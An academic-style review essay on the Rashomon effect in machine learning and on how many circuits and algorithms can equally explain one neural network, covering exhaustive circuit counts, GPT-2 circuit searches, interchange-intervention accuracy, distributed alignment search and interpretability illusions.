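The result is a full distribution, from which a researcher can calculate an average or a middle range. A model that is good in only a few of the resampled datasets has little influence on it. In a study of human T cells, the method linked the amount of HIV genetic material in the cells to LINC00486, a gene that researchers had not previously studied in connection with HIV. The data are observational, so this link is a lead for laboratory work and not evidence that the gene affects the virus.

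The distribution contains more detail than a range, but it needs more assumptions. Within each dataset, it gives every good model the same weight. For continuous classes such as linear regression, it usually weights sets of models by their volume in the space of coefficients. Nothing in the data supports these weights over others, and expressing the same models with different coefficients can change the volumes. Donnelly and colleagues also assume that models with error close to that of the real process have similar variable importances to it. Perfectly correlated inputs violate this assumption, because a model that uses only x1 would have the same error as one that uses only x2, but the importances of the two inputs would be swapped.

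### From decision trees to neural networks

How much a researcher can learn about a Rashomon set depends heavily on the class of models. For linear models and kernel regressions, a family of smooth non-linear models, Fisher and colleagues can bound model class reliance without listing any models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, notes that complete lists of the models quickly become too large to handle, which is why methods that find only the extremes are attractive.

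Complete lists are possible for small decision trees. There are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees of depth 4 on 20 yes-or-no features, so an algorithm has to discard most of them without looking at each one. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents an exact method that produces trees from best to worst, so a user can stop it early. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster method that doesn't guarantee a complete list. Whenever the algorithm considers splitting the data on a feature, it uses a quick approximation to estimate how good the finished tree could be. If the estimate is outside the tolerance, it drops that split and every tree that would grow from it.

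Every tree that PRAXIS returns is within the tolerance, but its approximation can cause it to miss others that qualify. On the 22 datasets with an exact list for comparison, PRAXIS found more than 98% of the trees on average. On one dataset with 472 features, it took 35 seconds, while SORTeD took more than 34 hours. Researchers also have practical methods for additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input, and for scoring systems with small whole-number points.

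No comparable method exists for neural networks. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, call the exact set generally intractable and instead train the same network 100 times with different random choices, then keep the runs that come close to the best. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), which deals with explanations of street scenes, used the same approach and found that 32 of 116 graph neural networks came within 5% of the best. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) recommends training one network and switching off random units to create variants of it, because this avoids repeated retraining.

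One accurate network that ignores a variable proves that accurate networks can do without it. But even if all 100 networks in a sample rely on the variable, a different architecture or training method might produce an accurate one that doesn't. The range of reliance found in a sample therefore lies within the true range, and nobody can say how much wider the true range is. The networks in these studies are also small. The largest that Apicella and colleagues trained was a 20-layer image classifier, and training a leading language model a hundred times would be prohibitively expensive.

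### Do good models have contradictory explanations?

Apicella and colleagues measured how many of their networks were nearly as good as the best, how often these networks made different predictions, and whether they relied on the same inputs when they agreed. For the last question, they used four attribution methods to check how far the highest-scoring inputs overlapped between pairs of networks that gave the same answer.

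The size of a Rashomon set is a poor guide to how much its members differ. Varying only the initial weights often left fewer networks within the tolerance than varying the order of the training data, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. On the three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms), their explanations also generally overlapped least. The differences were smaller on the two image datasets.

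Two explanations may differ because the models differ or because the attribution method is unreliable. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tried to tell these causes apart for models that predict house prices and wine quality. From 85 candidates, they kept those with errors within 15% of the best, which left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine. They explained each prediction with two popular attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, then changed the inputs slightly to see which inputs affected the predictions.

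With SHAP, two models had different top inputs in 10% of comparisons for houses and 12% for wine. In 76% of these cases for houses and 66% for wine, the models' measured sensitivities did not differ in the way the explanations implied. With LIME, the top inputs differed in only 3% of comparisons for houses and under 1% for wine. Spieker and colleagues conclude that many contradictions between good models come from the explanation method, and that LIME's agreement could too, if it tends to pick the same input whatever the model does. The datasets were simple and all 16 house-price models belonged to one family, so contradictions may be more common elsewhere. Still, the result is a good reason to test how models behave before concluding from conflicting attributions that they use different strategies.

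### Freedom to choose or arbitrary decisions

Researchers disagree about whether large Rashomon sets are useful. Rudin and colleagues think they mostly are, because a large set probably contains a simple model. Suppose every complex model has a simple neighbour that makes similar predictions. If the Rashomon set has room for many well-separated complex models, each has its own simple neighbour, so the set must contain many simple models too. On the loan data, Rudin and colleagues found a decision tree with seven leaves that was about 72% accurate, roughly the same as the complex models. A bank could use this tree and see directly how it makes each prediction. The bank could also search the set for a model that treats groups more equally, or one whose predicted risk never falls when a person's record gets worse.

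The argument depends on simple models being close to complex ones, which the paper defends mainly for noisy tabular data. The paper doesn't show that a readable model could replace a network that processes images or text.

Other researchers worry about people whose outcome depends on which good model an institution picks, a problem they call predictive multiplicity. Measures of it include ambiguity, the share of people for whom at least two models in the set give different predictions, and discrepancy, the largest number of predictions that could change if the institution switched to another model in the set.

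Accuracy alone only loosely limits how often two equally accurate models disagree. Two yes-or-no models disagree on a case only when exactly one of them is wrong. If each misclassifies 28% of loan applicants, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 56% of applicants.

In practice, equally accurate models can disagree much less than the theoretical limit. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Using records of more than 17,500 releases, they searched for simple scoring models that were about equally accurate and had similar gaps in error rates between groups. These models agreed with one another substantially more than in the theoretical worst case, probably partly because they all had the same form and were built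 under the same rules about which inputs may raise the predicted risk. So the existence of many good models does not establish that decisions are arbitrary, and an institution has to measure how often its own candidate models disagree.

Where the models still disagree, averaging them makes the result harder to explain, and people tend to dislike choosing one at random. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the good models assigns. A prisoner is then labelled high-risk only if all the good models give that label. But taking the lowest score can only reduce the number of people the tool flags, so it will miss more of those who go on to reoffend. External auditors had already found that RisCanvi misses many of them.

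## How many circuits and algorithms fit the same network?

Networks with a handful of neurons are the best place to count the explanations of one fixed model, because a computer can test nearly every candidate. Méloux and colleagues did this for networks that compute logic gates. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output.

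They tested two strategies that people use on larger models. In the circuit-first strategy, a researcher finds a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour by itself, then works out what its neurons compute. In the algorithm-first strategy, a researcher writes down an algorithm, then looks for neurons that hold its intermediate results.

### Counting explanations of a tiny network

The circuit-first search tested every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and kept those that made no errors. It then went through each remaining circuit layer by layer and listed the logic gates that fit each neuron's activations. The XOR network contained 85 error-free circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

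The algorithm-first search tested different ways to place two hand-picked XOR algorithms in the same network. For each placement, the program gave neurons the values they take on another input and checked whether the output matched the algorithm's prediction. The share of correct predictions is called interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). The search found 159 placements with perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm.

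The team then trained many more networks on various gates. As the two hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons each, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search, excluding networks in which the search found none. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The circuit-first figures are lower bounds because the program skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

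Networks that learned several gates at once had fewer explanations, presumably because they had fewer spare neurons. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates and then levelled off. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar small networks, also found many more equivalent circuits in wider networks. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly linked to uniqueness.

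Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They gave it narrow final layers of three neurons each so that they could search that part exhaustively, and they found 3,209 valid circuits in it. Each circuit reproduces the whole network's answers when joined to the untouched earlier layers. So many circuits can fit the same network even with realistic data, although the part they searched was still tiny.

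### What the counts are made of

The paper lists all the readings of one small circuit in a second XOR network. One first-layer neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one input is 1, and lowest when both are 1. Each reading has to convert this activation into a yes-or-no value. The neuron computes "not both" if the cut-off is low and "neither" if it is high. Both readings are correct, but each leaves out a distinction that the neuron makes. Much of the ambiguity behind the large numbers of readings therefore comes from allowing only two-valued explanations.

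Other readings differ only in situations that never arise. In four of the listed explanations, the output neuron reads two neurons, P and Q, that always have opposite values. Four different gates then fit equally well:

| P | Q | Does it occur? | NOT P | Q | P implies Q | Q AND NOT P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
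| 1 | 1 | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit-first search cannot distinguish these gates because it checks readings only on ordinary runs. Setting P and Q by hand to the combinations in the last two rows could distinguish them, because each gate gives a different pair of outputs there.

The algorithm-first search, which does intervene, found far fewer explanations of this second network. Of 56 possible XOR formulas, four had perfect placements, with 12 placements in total. By the standard rules of logic, the four formulas form two pairs, and the formulas within each pair differ only in whether a neuron's high value counts as true or false. Ignoring this difference in labelling leaves two formulas with six placements in total, and the longer formula is the shorter one with a redundant step added. The remaining ambiguity is mostly about location. For example, the step "at least one input is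 1" fits either of two neurons.

I would therefore not read the 45,500 explanations as 45,500 rival theories of the network. But even after these corrections, more than one explanation gets a perfect score on the field's own tests. The team also found several explanations in untrained networks that happened to compute a gate, so a perfect score doesn't show that training produced the mechanism.

### Two GPT-2 circuits with little in common

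Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but a researcher can search for one that differs from those already found. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, mainly with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with about 32,500 connections between its components.

Their main task was indirect object identification, a standard test in circuit research. Given "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Anna" to "Ben". The search gives every connection e a learned score l_e and adjusts the scores to minimise

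fidelity loss + λ_s · sparsity loss + λ_c · completeness loss + λ_o · overlap loss

The first three terms favour a circuit that does the task alone, has few connections, and leaves the rest of the network unable to do the task. The new term is

overlap loss = (1 / number of connections) × Σ σ(l_e), summed over connections in earlier circuits

where σ(l_e) lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the score, so the search pays for reusing old connections. To test a circuit, the researchers set the signals on all other connections to zero.

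On the name task, a search that penalized overlap found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both scored 100%. The circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in at least one of them. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks of grammar and code, pairs of circuits scored between 91% and 100% and shared 5% to 11% of their connections. Without the overlap penalty, two runs of the search on the name task produced circuits that shared 18.5%.

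The two circuits overlap much more in components than in connections, with 64.2% of their components in common. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because each circuit includes about 70% of all components, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 54%.

### Eleven shared connections, then three

Chen and colleagues repeated the search until they had 20 circuits for the name task, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. Together the circuits use 7,382 connections, but only 11 appear in all 20. They conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core.

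But 11 shared connections is also more than chance would produce. Each circuit contains just under 3% of the network's connections, so 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have none in common. They would also use about 14,000 connections in total, roughly twice as many as these did. When the researchers ran the 11 shared connections alone, they still got more than 90% of the answers right. The circuits therefore seem to share a small core mechanism, while their other connections vary from run to run.

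The team then searched within the 11 for the smallest circuit that still works and found a chain of three connections, running from the input to the first layer's perceptron, then to one attention head near the end of the network, then to the output. The chain alone scores 86.7%. None of its connections feed the part of the head that sets its attention weights, so the head in effect averages over all the words so far. In that average, the two names differ mainly in that one occurs twice, so the chain probably does little more than favour the name that occurs once.

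The three connections looked essential at first. Removing them from the circuits found earlier cut average accuracy to 52.3%, about the level of guessing. When the researchers excluded these connections from the search, they found no circuit that scored above 80%.

This changed when they split the task by word order. The person who receives the drink is named first in the example above and second in the other version, "Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to". For each version separately, the search found sparse circuits that worked well without the three connections. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the core is not essential.

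I think the split proves less than that. Within each version, the correct answer is always in the same position, so a circuit can succeed by always outputting the first name in one version and the second in the other, without detecting which name is repeated. This shortcut doesn't work on the full task. Whether or not the new circuits use it, success on the two easier tasks doesn't show that a circuit can do the original one without the core.

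### Does the intact model use both circuits?

A circuit that works with the rest of the model switched off may not be the one the full model uses. In the earlier network with two pathways, removing one pathway left the output unchanged because the other still produced it. If GPT-2 had two independent mechanisms, removing one should have a similar effect.

When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46.2%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the 96 missing connections, which the two circuits share, were vital, or connections outside the second circuit interfered with it. Some drop was expected because the search rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task, but the result is hard to reconcile with two mechanisms that each support the task independently. The results for the small core make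 me suspect that the shared connections were vital.

The team also cut the three core connections in the otherwise intact model:

| Core connections removed | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The three connections form a chain, so cutting one blocks any signal that travels along the whole chain. That cut barely changed accuracy, so the intact model can do without this path, even though the path scores 86.7% on its own. The large drop after a second cut must involve other paths that run through these connections.

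Language models can also compensate for removed parts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how, when one layer's attention heads are removed, a later layer appears to take over their function. GPT-2 has similar backup heads for the name task, which stay largely inactive until the main heads are removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the effect by comparing a head's direct contribution to the model's preference for the right answer with how much that preference drops when the head is removed. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the preference by only 0.2, later parts have made up the other 0.3.

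Backups make it hard to interpret a test that runs one circuit alone. Such a test removes all the other circuits, which activates any backups in the one being tested. The circuit then passes even if part of it does nothing in a normal run. Chen and colleagues say that their circuits are not backups because they are all active in a normal run. Their tests cannot establish this because they run each circuit alone, and they would need to show that each one contributes while the others are also running.

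### The existence theorem

The same paper offers a proof that such pairs of circuits exist. It treats each connection e as adding an amount J_e(x) to the output scores for prompt x. It then supposes that there are two sets of connections, E_A and E_B, that overlap little and whose contributions match:

| Σ J_e(x) over E_A − Σ J_e(x) over E_B | ≤ δ for every prompt x and every output score

The theorem also requires that running a circuit alone changes no output score by more than δ, and that the model's top answer scores more than 2δ above the runner-up. Under these conditions, there are two circuits with little overlap that both give the full model's answers.

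The last step is sound because the leading answer can lose at most δ and a rival can gain at most δ, so the leading answer stays ahead. But the premises already include two sets with little overlap and circuits that stay close to the model, so almost nothing is left to prove.

An appendix contains an attempt to derive the matching pair by counting. The argument sorts all circuits of a given size into boxes by their contributions, rounded to a grid. If there are more circuits than boxes, two circuits must share a box. If one box holds enough circuits, two of them must also have little overlap.

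Counted as in the proof, GPT-2 has 12 × 13 = 156 removable parts, so there are at most 2^156 circuits. In the paper's bound, each number that has to match at least doubles the number of boxes. The guarantee therefore fails by the time 156 numbers have to match, for example one score on each of 156 prompts. The name task has far more prompts than that, because it uses 15 sentence templates and dozens of names.

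Sharing a box is also not enough, because it means only that two circuits resemble each other, and two useless circuits can resemble each other too. The case for many circuits in GPT-2 has to rest on the experiments.

### Stricter targets leave fewer circuits

One of those experiments suggests a way to narrow the set. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, from different random starting points with two targets. The looser target requires only that the circuit get the task right, while the stricter one requires it to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. The second task in the table is to complete the documentation of a Python function.

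| Task and target | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Connections in all circuits / in any circuit | Average size | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names, task only | 0.064 | 35 / 644 | 320 | 98.7% |
| Names, all probabilities | 0.340 | 226 / 787 | 499 | 97.0% |
| Python, task only | 0.109 | 329 / 3,241 | 1,749 | 99.8% |
| Python, all probabilities | 0.344 | 1,570 / 5,512 | 3,428 | 88.3% |

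The researchers suspect that the stricter target makes the search keep connections unrelated to the task. The larger circuits fit that view. But size alone doesn't explain the overlap on the name task, because two random circuits, each with 1.5% of the connections, would overlap by less than 1%.

I prefer to say that the stricter target requires a circuit to match more of the network's output. Many circuits can put "Anna" above "Ben", but fewer can also reproduce the probabilities of thousands of other words. The two accounts are compatible. The drawback of the stricter target is that the circuit then explains more than the behaviour someone wanted to understand. Even with this target, the least similar pair of circuits had only about a third of their connections in common.

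### Different circuits, same computation

Two different circuits can do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* on copying, the repeated-text task described earlier. They used five sets of words: four from different frequency bands, ranging from rare to common, and one mixed. Three runs per set in each of five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, produced 75 circuits.

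The circuits for rare words looked different from those for common words and were larger. But a circuit found on one frequency band generally worked on the others. The connections that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Swapping internal values between rare and common words also did not hurt performance.

To check that the procedure could detect different mechanisms, the team applied it to small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and it detected two mechanisms. For the copying task, they conclude that the search draws at random from many interchangeable circuits for a single computation. This fits the 11 shared connections in GPT-2 better than 20 competing mechanisms would. They did not look for differences between word positions or between features inside a component, so finer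 differences may exist.

Many researchers test a circuit by keeping all of a selected component's outgoing connections, even if the search selected only one of them. The study also found that this lenient test raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

Some searches do return nearly the same circuit every time. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, repeated its search with three random seeds and different examples, and the circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. Removing the 20 top-ranked connections also did more damage than removing any of 100 random sets of 20 lower-ranked ones. This is good evidence that the top-ranked connections matter, but the study did not search for alternative circuits as Chen and colleagues did, and 100 random sets are a tiny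 sample of the possible ones.

### Components, neurons and search methods

How consistent a circuit looks depends on the size of its parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five language models on six tasks, from addition to school science questions. For each prompt, they took the 10% of parts that an attribution method ranked highest. They defined a task's circuit as the parts that appeared for at least half of its prompts, and did this with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP:

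| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of a prompt's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Components here are attention heads and whole perceptron layers. The same components recur from prompt to prompt, largely because every task needs them. Removing the circuit for an unrelated task hurt performance almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits were perceptron layers. Individual neurons are specific to a task but hardly recur between prompts.

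The two attribution methods also produced different circuits for the same task, with an overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, so the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

Even how overlap is measured can determine the result. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared two versions of a network trained to write proof steps. The ten top-ranked attention heads in each version had an overlap of 0.666. But many heads had tied scores, and the software had broken the ties by list order. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

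Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, avoided the search problem by testing every combination of a small group of neurons. The model answered two-step questions, such as naming the villain opposed to the hero of *The Lion King*, where the intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz picked 12 influential neurons and set them to the values they take when the model answers only the first step, which often made the model give the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12.

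A few neurons, sometimes just one, were usually enough to change the answer. Where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it as well in 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. Such pairs were more common when the model was unsure, appearing in 13 of 15 low-confidence cases and 4 of 13 high-confidence ones. That makes sense, because many different small changes can flip a close decision. Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs to be tested on new data. The search also covered only 12 neurons per question, so it could have missed other subsets that would change a high-confidence answer.

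### Choosing a circuit by its score

Choosing the most faithful of many candidate circuits can mean choosing one that reproduces the model's answers less well than another. Geng and colleagues found this problem in the year-completion task and among circuits from four automatic search methods. Across four language-model tasks, with signals from other prompts as the replacement, the more faithful circuit reproduced the model's answers less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

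The average loss in those cases was only one or two percentage points, so most mistakes were between circuits of similar quality. With zeros as the replacement, the error rate rose to between 37.6% and 44.1%, and the average loss for one method was almost 12 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong rankings to the artificial conditions in which circuits are tested. A circuit's parts normally receive signals from the whole network. When the signals from outside the circuit are replaced, it may score well because it works with the replacements, not because it resembles what the model does. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had ranked wrongly and restored some of the intact model's signals around both circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs, including on new prompts.

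Each pair was tested with up to 50 random choices of signals, so chance could explain some of the results. Still, restoring about 5% of the groups of outside connections was enough in 60 pairs. A ranking of circuits by faithfulness therefore also reflects how well each circuit tolerates the test.

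## Can interventions show which algorithm a network runs?

A circuit shows which parts of a network produce a behaviour, but not what those parts compute. The usual theory for testing a proposed algorithm is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) developed into a general framework for interpretability. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a step of the algorithm gives the same output as changing the matching activations in the network.

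### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network receives three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. It could be using either of two algorithms:

- Add a and b to get s, then add c.
- Add b and c to get t, then add a.

Both always give the same answer, so ordinary outputs can't separate them. But they respond differently when someone replaces the intermediate result. An interchange intervention uses this difference. It needs two inputs, a base and a source, here (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 2). To test the first algorithm:

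1. Run the algorithm on the source and note that s = 9.
2. Run it on the base, but replace s = 3 with 9. It now returns 9 + 3 = 12.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations that supposedly hold s.
4. Run the network on the base, insert the recorded values, and check whether it outputs 12.

For the second algorithm, the swap replaces t = 5 with 7, so the prediction is 1 + 7 = 8.

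Repeating the test on many pairs of inputs gives the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) defined earlier. According to Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, if IIA is 100%, the algorithm faithfully explains the network under the interventions the researchers performed, though real networks rarely reach that score. IIA also needs a baseline, because guessing gets about 50% when yes and no answers are equally common.

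### Searching for the right direction

The researcher still has to find the activations that hold s. Suppose the network has two hidden neurons (the numbers are invented):

h1 = 0.6·s + 0.8·c

h2 = 0.8·s − 0.6·c

output = 1.4·h1 + 0.2·h2

The network outputs s + c. Its activations are (4.2, 0.6) on the base input and (7, 6) on the source input. Swapping only h1 produces 9.92, and swapping only h2 produces 7.08. Neither gives 12, the output when s takes its source value of 9 and c stays at its base value of 3, because each neuron mixes s with c. But the combination 0.6·h1 + 0.8·h2 equals s. Moving the base activations along the direction (0.6, 0.8) until this combination equals 9 gives (7.8, 5.4), and the network then outputs 12.

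Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for such directions automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer and the number of directions to use for each step. DAS starts with some rotation of the layer's coordinate axes. For each pair of inputs, it copies the chosen coordinates from the source run to the base run, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish. It then adjusts the rotation to make the algorithm's predicted answer more likely, while the network's own weights stay fixed. For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

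new activations = base + (v·source − v·base)·v

where v·source and v·base are the positions of the two activation vectors along v. Finally, the researcher measures IIA on new pairs. DAS can only test algorithms that somebody has already thought of, and in the tiny logic networks described earlier, more than one algorithm could reach a perfect score.

### A map flexible enough to fit anything

Causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. In principle, any invertible map from activations to new coordinates will do. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

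- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in suitable layers, to give each step of the algorithm its own neuron and leave at least one spare in each layer.
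- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

The result covers interchange interventions, which insert only values that some input would produce.

The proof works because the activations determine the input, so a flexible map can compute any step of any algorithm from them and write the result into one coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map only has to turn the mixed coordinates into activations that produce the predicted output, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The map can therefore perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

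The adding network shows why the second condition matters. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) have the same s and c and therefore the same activations, but t is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. No map can recover t from this layer, so the second algorithm does not fit.

If we add a third neuron that stores b and has no effect on the output, the three numbers t = b + c, a = s − b, and b describe the layer completely, so they can serve as new coordinates. In the base run, replacing t = 5 with 7 and converting back gives s = 3 and c = 5. The network then outputs 8, as the second algorithm would, and the two agree for every pair of inputs. But the network still only adds s and c. The map between the coordinates does the other arithmetic, using the b stored in the idle neuron.

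This map is linear but not a rotation, so both algorithms fit every pair if the researcher allows all linear maps. If the researcher allows only rotations, the first algorithm still fits every pair, but no choice of directions makes the second do so.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: the original neurons, rotations, and invertible neural networks of various sizes. They trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of items are either both equal or both unequal. They then tested whether it runs an algorithm that first checks if each pair is equal and then compares the two results. With rotations, IIA dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the network holds the two intermediate results in its earlier layers. With the invertible networks, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the drop disappeared. Even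 when the network being studied had random weights, the most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%.

One algorithm, which starts by copying the first item, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the flexible map was too small for it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it.

The team then used the name task from the previous section with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached 100% IIA in randomly initialised models of every size. It also aligned, though less well, with the trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

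The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the largest flexible map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start. The IIA of rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

The theorem doesn't cover the random models, because they don't solve the task. Alignment doesn't change this, since an invertible map has no effect on a run without a swap. The models give the predicted names only when someone intervenes. High IIA with poor ordinary accuracy is therefore a good warning that the map is solving the task.

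Another check is to test the map on names that weren't used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues did this, IIA was low, so the map had partly memorised the training names. A false alignment that passes this check is harder to find, but the check can't exclude one in principle, because the theorem also guarantees a map that works for every name if the network meets the five conditions.

### Linearity as an identifying assumption

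Allowing only rotations means assuming that the network stores each intermediate result along fixed directions, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Like the assumption that rain does not affect demand, this rules out rival explanations, but it is a claim about the system that needs its own support. If a rival algorithm fits only with a non-linear map, a researcher can dismiss it only by assuming that the network does not encode information that way. A low IIA is also ambiguous, because either the algorithm or the assumption about encoding could be wrong.

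The evidence for the assumption is mixed. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle lies in a plane, so a rotation can still isolate it if the researcher allows two directions. But other studies found that recurrent networks, an older design for processing sequences, use representations that are not linear in this sense.

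The IIA of rotations followed the model's accuracy during training, which seems like a reason to trust them. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot formalize it. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even rotations may do part of the task. The paper recommends them only where a researcher has reason to expect linear encoding.

### Dormant pathways

Even a single direction can give a misleading result. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. It has three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and its output is

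0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3

Normally the signal passes through h3. The neuron h1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The neuron h2 is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping h3 changes the output to 5, as expected. But swapping along an equal mix of h1 and h2 also changes the output to 5, because the activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The variation in h1 has pushed h2 away from 0, while h3 has not changed.

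Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to find a direction that records which name comes first. They searched the perceptron in layer 8, which earlier circuit research had found unimportant for the name task, and the residual stream just after it. They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means that the average preference is gone, and how often it flipped the answer:

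| What they swapped | Perceptron: preference reduced | Perceptron: answers flipped | Residual stream: preference reduced | Residual stream: answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

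For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three attention heads that mainly copy the name do not read that part.

The residual-stream direction passes these checks. The perceptron direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole perceptron slightly strengthens the right answer. The team also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the perceptron's weights with random numbers. So finding such a direction is not evidence that the perceptron learned anything about the order of the names.

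### What Makelov and Wu disagree about

Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and got similar figures, with an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the perceptron. They object to calling the effect an illusion. They argue that a direction's effect on the output is a real fact about the network, and that IIA measures how well people can control the model through that direction.

They also think 4% means DAS found nothing. A large drop in preference can leave behaviour unchanged, since lowering the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25% already counts as a reduction of about half. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the network usually share a signal, so three parts with an effect of this size could together flip the answer.

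Makelov and colleagues also searched for directions that make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This second experiment was weaker because they trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction supports only the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer". This criticism does not apply to the name task, because its tests used new names and sentences.

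Wu and colleagues' main technical objection is that removing the disconnected part of a good direction can make it look bad. In the copying network, the connected part of the h3 direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it with inputs 1 and 5 gives 1.8 instead of 5. But the swap formula requires a direction of length 1, and this one is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 changes the output to 5, which removes the discrepancy, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make it worse.

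The objection still applies in another form, because the check can't distinguish good directions from misleading ones in this network. Only one direction affects the output, so the connected part of the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling. The check is more informative in GPT-2, where the perceptron's output depends on up to 768 of 3,072 dimensions.

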